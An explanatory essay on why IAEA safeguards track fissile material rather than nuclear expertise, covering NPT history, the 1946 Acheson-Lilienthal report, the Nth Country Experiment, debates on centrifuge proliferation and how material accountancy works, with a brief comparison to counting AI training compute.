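# Why IAEA safeguards track fissile material rather than nuclear scientists, and whether AI compute could play the same part

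## Nuclear material, nuclear expertise and the work of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an organisation in the United Nations system, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civil nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. These checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, defines them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures for verifying that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into weapons. Madden reports that they apply in 192 states.

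A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it needs people who know what to do with them. That knowledge is not confined to states that have the bomb. Thousands of people in dozens of countries have some nuclear training: reactor operators, hospital physicists, fuel chemists, university lecturers and their students. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of quantities of material, not of these people. For 2023, the IAEA reported 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards at 1,367 facilities and other locations. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A shipment of plutonium from one plant to another must be recorded, but the IAEA makes no record when a student graduates in reactor physics.

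Explanations differ for why the IAEA tracks fissile material rather than nuclear scientists. Physicists tend to point to the scarcity of the material, diplomats to what governments would accept, and others to the difficulty of watching people. All three explanations depend on a few facts about uranium and plutonium.

### Two routes to weapons-usable material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, or fissions, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a reactor, operators hold this chain reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more. In a nuclear explosive, the number of fissions multiplies extremely fast. Only a few materials can sustain this fast chain reaction. Here, "fissile material" refers to those materials, which in practice are plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

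Natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight) that fissions readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is little more than 1%. Modern plants do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect large numbers of them, each passing slightly richer gas to the next.

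Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. Specialists call uranium below 20% low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above highly enriched; weapons programmes have generally aimed at about 90%. Simple arithmetic suggests that a plant making reactor fuel has already done most of the work of reaching that level. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If the plant loses none of the 7, it must remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 4%, which leaves 168. To reach 90%, it must then remove nearly all of those 168. So about five-sixths of the unwanted atoms have gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, but they also spend most of their effort at the low levels of enrichment.

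The other route starts inside the reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. This happens in every power reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel, whether or not anyone intends it, and plutonium typically makes up about 1% of the fuel that comes out. The plutonium cannot be used in a weapon while it is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it from the used fuel chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Two isotopes of uranium cannot be separated this way. Reprocessing is difficult because the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding.

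Both processes have civil uses. Enrichment supplies most of the world's reactors with fuel, and France, among others, reprocesses used fuel to recycle the plutonium. A government can therefore have a legitimate reason for owning either kind of plant. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021) notes that some of the materials in civil use, and the plants that produce and process them, can also serve a weapons programme. The IAEA's categories reflect this by putting practically all plutonium under a single heading, whatever kind of reactor it came from. The only exception is plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238, an isotope too hot to be of interest for weapons.

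Safeguards cover much more than fissile material in the narrow sense. In its anniversary booklet *Staying Ahead of the Game*, the IAEA (2007) includes natural uranium and even depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, because they are the starting point for the two routes to a nuclear explosive. It excludes radioactive sources that contain no nuclear material, however dangerous they are. Hospitals often shield their radiation sources with depleted uranium, and safeguards then apply to the shield but not to the source inside it, even though the source could kill somebody. The agency tracks materials because they belong to a chain that can lead to a nuclear explosive, not because they are hazardous.

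### What states promised, and what the agency does

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. An American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear plants under international control had already failed. From the start, the new agency's two tasks were to spread the benefits of nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose.

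Most of the agency's present authority comes from a later agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. According to the US Department of Energy, President Kennedy had worried in 1963 that the world might have 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires these parties to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, which they do by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

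In return, they receive two undertakings. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and encourages the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials, and scientific and technological information". Article IV partly explains why safeguards don't track scientists. It encourages countries to share nuclear knowledge, so an agency that treated nuclear training as a warning sign would be working against half of its mandate.

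The safeguards agreements also cover material rather than expertise. A comprehensive agreement gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all "source or special fissionable material" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities (quoted in IAEA, 2024). India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to offer for safeguards.

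A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement reports to the IAEA its stocks of nuclear material, its imports and exports, the flows through its plants and the design of those plants. Inspectors then visit, take measurements and compare them with the reports. The agency calls this material accountancy and likens it to financial accounting. Seals and cameras help show that nobody has moved anything between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives agency figures for 2025 of nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. In 2022 the IAEA counted about 275 inspectors who regularly went on site, a small staff for the task. The whole verification effort cost about 148 million euros in 2020, which the US Department of Energy compares with the New York City police budget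 of more than 5 billion dollars.

### An alarm, not a lock

An audit can establish that material is missing or that a state is refusing access, but it cannot control what the state does next. The IAEA describes its role as "sounding the alarm" so that other mechanisms can respond. Inspectors report to Vienna, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Governments then decide whether to impose sanctions, negotiate or do nothing. Safeguards also have deterrence as a stated aim, but they can deter a state only if it fears early discovery.

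North Korea is the clearest case in which safeguards succeeded at detection but did not keep a country from getting the bomb. In the early 1990s the IAEA found that North Korea's declarations did not match evidence from inspectors and other sources. The Board asked for access to sites that might have settled the question, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea withdrew from the NPT a decade later and exploded a nuclear device in 2006, thirteen years after the Board's report.

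Iran shows a different limit, since the alarm depends on inspectors having access. Before Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. (Of the 1,000 atoms in the example above, about 12 would remain at that level, 7 of them uranium-235.) According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, which covers the agency's findings of November 2026, inspectors have not returned to the key facilities since the strikes, and the fate of the stockpile is uncertain. The agency therefore cannot conclude that no material has been diverted, which is not the same as finding that Iran has diverted any. The Board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years.

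Even when safeguards run smoothly, the agency can reach either of two conclusions about a state. The stronger is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, which implies that the agency also looked for hidden material and found no sign of it. The weaker covers only the material the state declared, which is what the agency can account for with most confidence. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad on the agency's statement for 2025, lists 75 states in the stronger category and 95 in the weaker. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that the agency considers the stronger conclusion possible only where a state has also brought into force an Additional Protocol, a later agreement that provides more information and wider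 access. Of the 95 states, 63 had a protocol in force, but the agency had not finished evaluating them.

### Three kinds of expertise

The term "nuclear scientist" is loose, which causes much confusion about whether anyone could track such people. It covers at least three kinds of expertise, which differ in how many people have them and how states acquire them.

Universities teach general nuclear science, including how nuclei behave, how reactors work and how radiation affects tissue. It is in textbooks, and the IAEA actively spreads it. One of the agency's fellowship programmes, which pays for young women to take master's degrees in nuclear subjects, had reached 760 fellows when the IAEA (2025) reported on its recent work. In a brochure on safeguards, the agency summarises its mission as widening access to the benefits of nuclear science "while safeguarding nuclear material and technology".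 A register of everyone with this training would be long, and the overwhelming majority of people on it would never work on a weapon.

Running fuel-cycle plants takes more specialized skill. Someone who understands the theory of a centrifuge may be unable to keep thousands of them spinning for a year. Much of what operators know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and pass on in person, and which documents do not fully convey. Documents and parts can still save a newcomer years. The network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of all nuclear expertise, operating skill is the most closely tied to the material the IAEA accounts for, because people use it in the plants that inspectors visit, but they can also take that skill elsewhere.

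Weapon design is the knowledge of how to turn fissile material into a device that explodes. It has no civil industry, the governments that have it keep it secret, and nuclear engineering degrees do not teach it. This knowledge can outlast the weapons. South Africa built nuclear devices, dismantled them and then joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA was then able to check the country's declarations, reconstruct the programme's history and verify what had become of the uranium, but it had no comparable procedure for what the designers remembered.

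A proposal to "watch the scientists" can therefore mean keeping files on students, following the careers of plant engineers or looking for a small group of people whose existence their government denies. These approaches raise different objections and would probably produce different amounts of useful information.

The same choice between counting things and watching people has recently come up for artificial intelligence. An AI chip is a specialised processor, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. In a training run, these chips adjust a model over weeks or months until it performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in the run. In principle, it is simple to calculate as the number of chips times the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and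 the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, house and power, whereas weights and research ideas can leave a building on a drive or in an employee's head. The question is whether inspectors could count training compute as the IAEA counts plutonium and uranium, and whether they would learn as much from the count.

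## The argument that material, not knowledge, is the bottleneck

American officials worked out the argument for controlling nuclear material in early 1946, eleven years before the IAEA existed. That January the Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how atomic energy might come under international control, and the committee handed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its best-known member, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They worked for more than seven weeks and toured Los Alamos and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,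 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, presents their conclusions.

### A problem with "definable boundaries"

The consultants thought secrecy might delay other countries but offered no lasting protection, though many Americans then believed their country could keep the bomb a secret. The basic science was already worldwide, they argued, and competent physicists everywhere knew the principal findings behind the bomb. The industry that a bomb programme needs was also much the same industry that countries were building anyway to raise their standard of living.

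Acheson's committee imagined a country with enough industry, scientists and raw material to build a bomb within five years. It estimated that the facts the United States would have to disclose to negotiate controls might save that country as much as a year, leaving it with at least four years of work. This was only a judgement, and it left out information about constructing the bomb itself, which the committee proposed to withhold until the last stage. But the committee had every reason to value the secret. One of its members was General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

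If the knowledge had already spread, control had to rest on something else, and the consultants used physics to argue for uranium. As far as anyone knew, only the lightest and heaviest atomic nuclei could release energy on a large scale. Light nuclei do so by fusing, as they do in the sun, at temperatures of many millions of degrees. Heavy nuclei do so by splitting, and uranium was the only reasonably abundant natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can turn thorium, a slightly more common metal, into an explosive material, but only with uranium to start it. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants said, protection would be "vastly more difficult". Because atomic energy depended on uranium, the problem had "definable boundaries", and controlling uranium was enough to control the bomb even though the knowledge had spread.

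This argument holds even if weapons knowledge is hard to get, because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however brilliant their designers are. An inspector who can account for all the material therefore does not need to find out what the designers know.

The consultants asked only for a boundary that would hold for a decade or two. They suspected that people might never reproduce the sun's reactions on earth, but the United States did it in a hydrogen bomb in 1952. A hydrogen bomb still needs fissile material, however, because it uses a fission bomb to reach the necessary temperature. The consultants also understood that rich uranium ores occurred only under very special conditions, which would limit the area that anyone had to watch. Prospectors have since found workable deposits on every inhabited continent. Enriched uranium and separated plutonium remain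 scarce, so the argument now has to rest on the difficulty of enrichment and separation.

### Ownership rather than inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. Under such a system, which the IAEA now uses, states run their own nuclear plants and inspectors check on them. Peaceful and military programmes mostly involve the same steps, so inspectors at a national plant would be policing activities that a government could turn to weapons whenever it chose. Each government would suspect its neighbours of doing so, and this suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

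The consultants also worried about the practical burden of inspection. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of guarding against diversion, which is more than the IAEA now has for the whole world. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and check where scientists, many technologists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that able people would want the job, which they compared to joining the squads that had enforced Prohibition. They also pointed out that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

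They proposed international ownership instead. A new authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and would do its own research to keep up with the field. Any mine owned by someone else would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to establish what the ore was for. Governments could then leave most other research free. The first serious discussion of tracking scientists therefore treated it as a drawback of relying on inspection, and control of the material was partly a way to avoid it.

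President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to take the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added terms of his own. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, he presented the proposal on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet Union answered with a different one five days later. Baruch wanted violators to face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted states to outlaw and destroy atomic bombs at the outset, when only the United States had any, while the Americans meant to give theirs up later. In May 1948 the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. The talks lapsed in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

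Persbo, Mayo and Peterson (2005), in *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards*, attribute the failure to Soviet mistrust of Western intentions. Wu also faults the American side for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. The main disputes were over the veto, sanctions and the order of the steps, not over whether uranium was the right thing to control. When governments founded the IAEA a decade later, they kept the focus on material but dropped international ownership, so the agency has always run a system close to the one the consultants thought could not work.

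### How much of an obstacle was know-how?

The Manhattan Project's spending is the usual evidence that the material was the hard part. The project cost about 1.9 billion dollars up to the end of 1945, and more than four-fifths of that went to the two sites that made the material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took over 60% of the total, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, took the rest of that share. Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, took about 4%.

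These shares exaggerate the difference. The government paid for several enrichment methods at once because nobody knew which would work, and a later country could skip the ones that worked poorly. Spending is also a bad measure of how hard it is to find people, since Los Alamos employed some of the best physicists alive and their salaries were tiny compared with the price of a factory.

The Soviet Union had much of the design for its first atomic bomb before it could produce the plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy four years later, a little over a year after its first plutonium-producing reactor reached full power. The stolen design probably saved some time, but the Soviet Union still had to build the reactor to make the plutonium.

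The Livermore laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, tested design knowledge more directly. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because intelligence analysts had been asking which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published what the US government has declassified about the experiment.

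The participants could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and required about three person-years of effort. The participants submitted their final draft in December 1966.

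Nobody built the device; experts judged the design on paper in the hypothetical "test" of April 1967. After the last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the project's report, told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck, with a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. Unlike the wartime scientists, the participants knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

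Most of a weapons programme lay outside the experiment. The participants assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories and a production complex able to turn out five to ten weapons a year. They did not have to obtain plutonium, work with it, or get several hundred people to run a plant. Plutonium is the major expense in the report's cost estimate, which includes about 60 million dollars for a reactor and the plants to process uranium and plutonium, and about 10 million a year to run them. The country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

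The three physicists were not typical either. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because Livermore had selected these three from the top quarter of American PhD physicists. He also remarked that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding than blueprints, which is the difficulty of tacit knowledge. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that, by the mid-1960s, secrecy about weapon design would not have stopped a state that had a few very good physicists. It does not show how much skill a state needs to produce the material, because the experiment took that skill for granted.

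During the same years, American laboratories and universities trained thousands of foreign scientists and engineers under Atoms for Peace, the programme that grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 speech. At a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, scientists from the United States and other countries presented formerly secret methods, including the chemistry of reprocessing. More than a thousand Indians trained in the United States between the mid-1950s and 1974, when India exploded its first nuclear device. The plutonium for that device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use.

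Persbo and colleagues call the IAEA's two objectives contradictory because spreading nuclear energy also spreads the fundamentals of weapons technology. Training and material both contributed in India's case, but most countries that received training never made a weapon. Miller's (2017) *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* challenges the conventional wisdom that civil programmes turn into military ones. The rarity of proliferation fits the scarcity argument, since many countries had trained people and very few had plutonium or highly enriched uranium that they were free to use. It fits just as well with the simpler explanation that most of these countries did not want a bomb.

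### What makes an input worth counting

The evidence about costs and designs concerns how hard each input is to get, which is a separate question from whether inspectors can usefully count it. Suppose an inspector wants to use a count of some input to conclude that a state has not made a bomb.

The conclusion follows only if a bomb requires the input, since otherwise the state might have used something else. The input must also be hard to make. If a state could produce it in any workshop, a correct count would soon be out of date. The inspector must be able to measure it in fixed units without relying on the operator's word for the amount. It also helps if making or holding the input leaves signs that outsiders can detect, because a state might hide some of it.

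The last condition is that nobody can copy the thing being tracked. Accounting depends on this because it checks whether what was there, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what is there now. Taking a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves the store a kilogram lighter. But an engineer can leave a plant with copies of its drawings while the originals stay there, and the plant's records may not show that anyone else has them.

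| Condition | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a bomb | Yes, with no practical substitute | Yes, though many different people can supply it |
| Hard to make | Yes: it takes enrichment, or a reactor and reprocessing | General training is easy to get; skill in running plants or designing weapons takes years |
| Measurable | Yes, by weight, isotopic make-up and radiation | Hardly: one can count people and degrees, but not ability |
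| Detectable | Partly: reactors and large plants are conspicuous, small plants and stored material are not | Seldom, apart from publications and career records |
| Impossible to copy | Yes | No: teaching and documents multiply it |

Expertise is as necessary for a nuclear weapon as plutonium, and the more specialised kinds are hard to acquire, which short versions of the argument understate. But expertise is hard to track because nobody can measure it and it multiplies. A lecturer who teaches ten students still has the knowledge, and now they have it too. A register of experts would not help inspectors much either, because a physicist who cannot be accounted for may have changed jobs, while a kilogram of plutonium that cannot be accounted for has few innocent explanations.

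Detection is the weakest point in the case for tracking material. Highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a modest thickness of lead blocks most of it. Inspectors can tolerate this as long as production remains hard, because a state that wants material for a bomb will probably have to take it from a plant they already visit. If production became easy, a state could make its own supply at an undeclared site.

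### Chemical and biological weapons

Treaties also ban chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients meet these conditions less well than plutonium does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their activities with listed chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals of greatest concern, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Inspectors have also watched states destroy their declared stockpiles. Counting chemicals has limits because many of the ingredients have large civil uses and an ordinary chemical industry can make them. The treaty therefore bans any toxic chemical meant for a weapon, listed or not.

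The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate and no system of material accounting. It forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Microbes reproduce, so a state with one vial can quickly grow a large stock. An inspector who confirmed that the vial was still in its freezer would therefore learn almost nothing about how much the state had.

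As the scarcity argument predicts, inspectors keep the most exact accounts where the ingredient is scarcest, and none where it reproduces. But politics could also have produced much of this pattern. When governments negotiated the biological treaty, the United States had already renounced its biological weapons, many officials thought such weapons had little military value, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly to protect its drug companies' commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. Three treaties are too few to separate the effect of the ingredients from that of politics.

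Governments did not set up an international register of microbiologists, even though counting biological material is close to useless. This suggests that the ease of counting plutonium was not their only reason for leaving nuclear scientists alone. Scarcity may explain why inspectors count fissile material, but the reluctance to watch scientists seems to need further explanation.

### When states can make the material themselves

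Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes what looks like the argument's strongest premise, that the material is hard to make. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of the gas centrifuge. He concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

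Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which pumped uranium gas through barriers to separate the isotopes. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as 20 million dollars.

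*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 said that enrichment plants would probably always be huge and need a lot of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature".

Governments tried to keep the centrifuge secret, with little success. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, developed a reliable centrifuge bearing while working in the Soviet Union, which lost its advantage once he was free to share what he knew. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*).

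The United States then tried to keep control of gas centrifuge technology. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* records that Washington had already opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954, and that in 1960 it agreed with its allies to put the technology under secrecy controls. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission did not expect the secrecy to last long. The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) describes their warnings, more than half a century earlier, that determined countries could build centrifuge plants in secret. An internal American assessment from the same period estimated that some 20 to 30 countries had the engineering skills to design and build such a plant.

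In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reviews Kemp's evidence and reports that 13 of the 20 states that have built enrichment plants did so without outside help, and that several of the others could have managed alone. Kemp said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges in the 1970s and 1980s.

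Centrifuge plants are also harder to detect. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical one uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a catering business, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Centrifuge plants also leak little gas, so outsiders are unlikely to find a hidden one unless they already know where to look.

If Kemp is right, fissile material no longer clearly meets the condition of being hard to make, and it is even harder to detect than before. He concludes that institutions built around technology will be inadequate, and that governments should address the reasons states want bombs. That would be a large retreat from the 1946 idea that the problem has physical boundaries.

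Even if Kemp is right, the material still matters. A state with its own centrifuges still needs machines, uranium and time to produce every kilogram. A bomb still requires that material, which can be measured and cannot be copied. Kemp's argument undermines the inference from "all the declared material is present" to "this state has no bomb". That inference was sound when nobody could make highly enriched uranium without a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. Today it depends on finding plants that a state has not declared.

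Kemp also describes what states could do, but their actual record is less alarming. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares dedicated weapons projects by start date. All those that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have been quicker and more successful, since the technology had become easier.

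These figures are awkward for Kemp's argument, but they do not show that material is the bottleneck. The scarce input may have been the ability to run a large technical organisation, which is a kind of know-how. Kemp himself told MIT News that states "must know how to run a research and development program", and that poor institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Alternatively, treaties, export controls and inspections may have slowed the later projects and forced them into hiding. War and air strikes also interrupted some projects, including Iraq's. And the states that still wanted a bomb after 1970 were mostly less industrialised than those that had built one before. Ten cases are too few to choose between these explanations.

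Jenkins notes that Kemp does not want to abolish controls and accepts that they make a programme harder, which narrows the dispute. A state that cannot buy centrifuges has to develop its own, fix the faults and often settle for poorer machines, all of which takes time. Because safeguards are meant to detect a programme rather than physically stop it, this delay is valuable if somebody notices the programme before the delay ends.

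Kemp's alternative is to reduce the threats that make states want nuclear weapons and to strengthen the stigma against having them. He takes chemical and biological weapons as a precedent, but the history of chemical weapons supports him only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union built the largest chemical stockpiles, and neither became an outcast for it. This doesn't fit his account, in which a very small number of dictators built chemical weapons, were shunned by other states, and saw their regimes collapse. The stigma may well restrain governments today, but it formed late and was slow to affect the strongest states.

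Kemp's argument is stronger for the countries that could have built a bomb and did not. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges independently but never produced weapons. Kemp thinks most such states are content to have the capability, and value good economic and security ties more than an arsenal. The bottleneck for these countries is now a political decision, rather than material or knowledge. Their neighbours cannot inspect that decision directly, but they may learn that it has changed if the accounts show that material is missing from a reactor or a store.

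## How nuclear material is counted, and how exact the count is

Governments that rely on the accounts for a warning need to know how small a loss the accounts can reveal. The IAEA applies the same basic procedure at ordinary power reactors and large reprocessing plants, but it can detect smaller losses at the reactors, where the uranium and plutonium sit inside numbered fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. At a large reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes dissolved in acid, and measurement errors could hide the loss of enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

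### From declaration to conclusion

Before a plant receives any nuclear material, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant's layout, its equipment, the expected flows of material and the operator's plans for measuring them. The agency uses this to decide where to take measurements, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel, so it does not cover ore in a mine.

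The plant is then divided on paper into material balance areas. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022, defines such an area as one where all nuclear material entering or leaving can be measured, and where the amount inside can be established when necessary. It might be a storeroom or one stage of a chemical process. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate but require more measurements. If a stage involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it so that inspectors can concentrate on what enters and leaves.

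Within each area the operator records material in batches, measuring plutonium in grams and enriched uranium in grams of both total uranium and uranium-235. Fuel assemblies and sealed drums are fairly easy to record because each can be identified individually. Powders, liquids and gases are harder because the operator has to calculate their plutonium or uranium content from their weight or volume and a chemical analysis.

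The operator also has to record changes that occur without anyone moving material. Reactors consume uranium-235 and produce plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so nearly 5% of any stored amount decays into another element, americium, each year.

The national authority collects the operators' figures and reports them to the IAEA. According to the agency, these reports contained almost a million entries in 2014.

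Usually once a year, the operator clears out as much of the process equipment as possible and measures what is there. The result goes into the balance equation:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If it finds only 390 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. MUF can also be negative, when the plant seems to have gained plutonium. Neither result is unusual, because instruments have errors, clerks make mistakes, and some material stays behind in pipes, filters and the corners of equipment. Specialists call this residue hold-up, and some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

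So far every number has come from the operator or the state, and the state is the party under inspection. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and take their own measurements. They don't repeat every measurement. At a store of fresh fuel, for example, they might count all the assemblies but test only enough of them to have a 50% chance of finding a gross defect.

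These independent measurements matter because a state can hide a loss in more than one way. It can keep honest books and hope that the missing material passes for measurement error. Or it can falsify the books so that the balance equation gives zero, perhaps by exaggerating how much plutonium went out with the waste. The equation cannot reveal this, but an inspector who measures the waste can. The IAEA also has to consider cruder methods, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another plant during an inspection.

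Seals and cameras save inspectors from having to remeasure everything on each visit. A fibre-optic seal, for example, has a unique pattern of light, which an inspector can check for signs of tampering. If the seal on a container is intact, the last measurement of its contents still holds. Cameras cover places that staff have to use, such as the pools where used fuel cools. Together with the visits, these devices give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material has been since somebody last measured it. In an explanatory article, Georgia Tech describes this as a chain of verification over time, which breaks when someone removes a camera or opens a seal. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work.

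Finally, the operator, the national authority and the IAEA each compare the MUF with the error they expect from the measurements. If the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain, the IAEA asks for an explanation and may want the operator to measure again. It sends the state separate statements of the inspectors' findings and its own conclusions, and uses the results in its annual conclusions about every state. The IAEA says it cannot offer absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead.

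### How much, and how soon

The agency also has to decide how large a loss would matter. Its unit is the significant quantity, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The uranium figures count only uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At the 4% typical of reactor fuel, it takes nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium to contain 75 kg.

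Inspectors also need to detect a loss early, because an alarm is of little use once the bomb exists. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, which it calls the conversion time. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the corresponding goals for detecting a loss as one month, three months and one year in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

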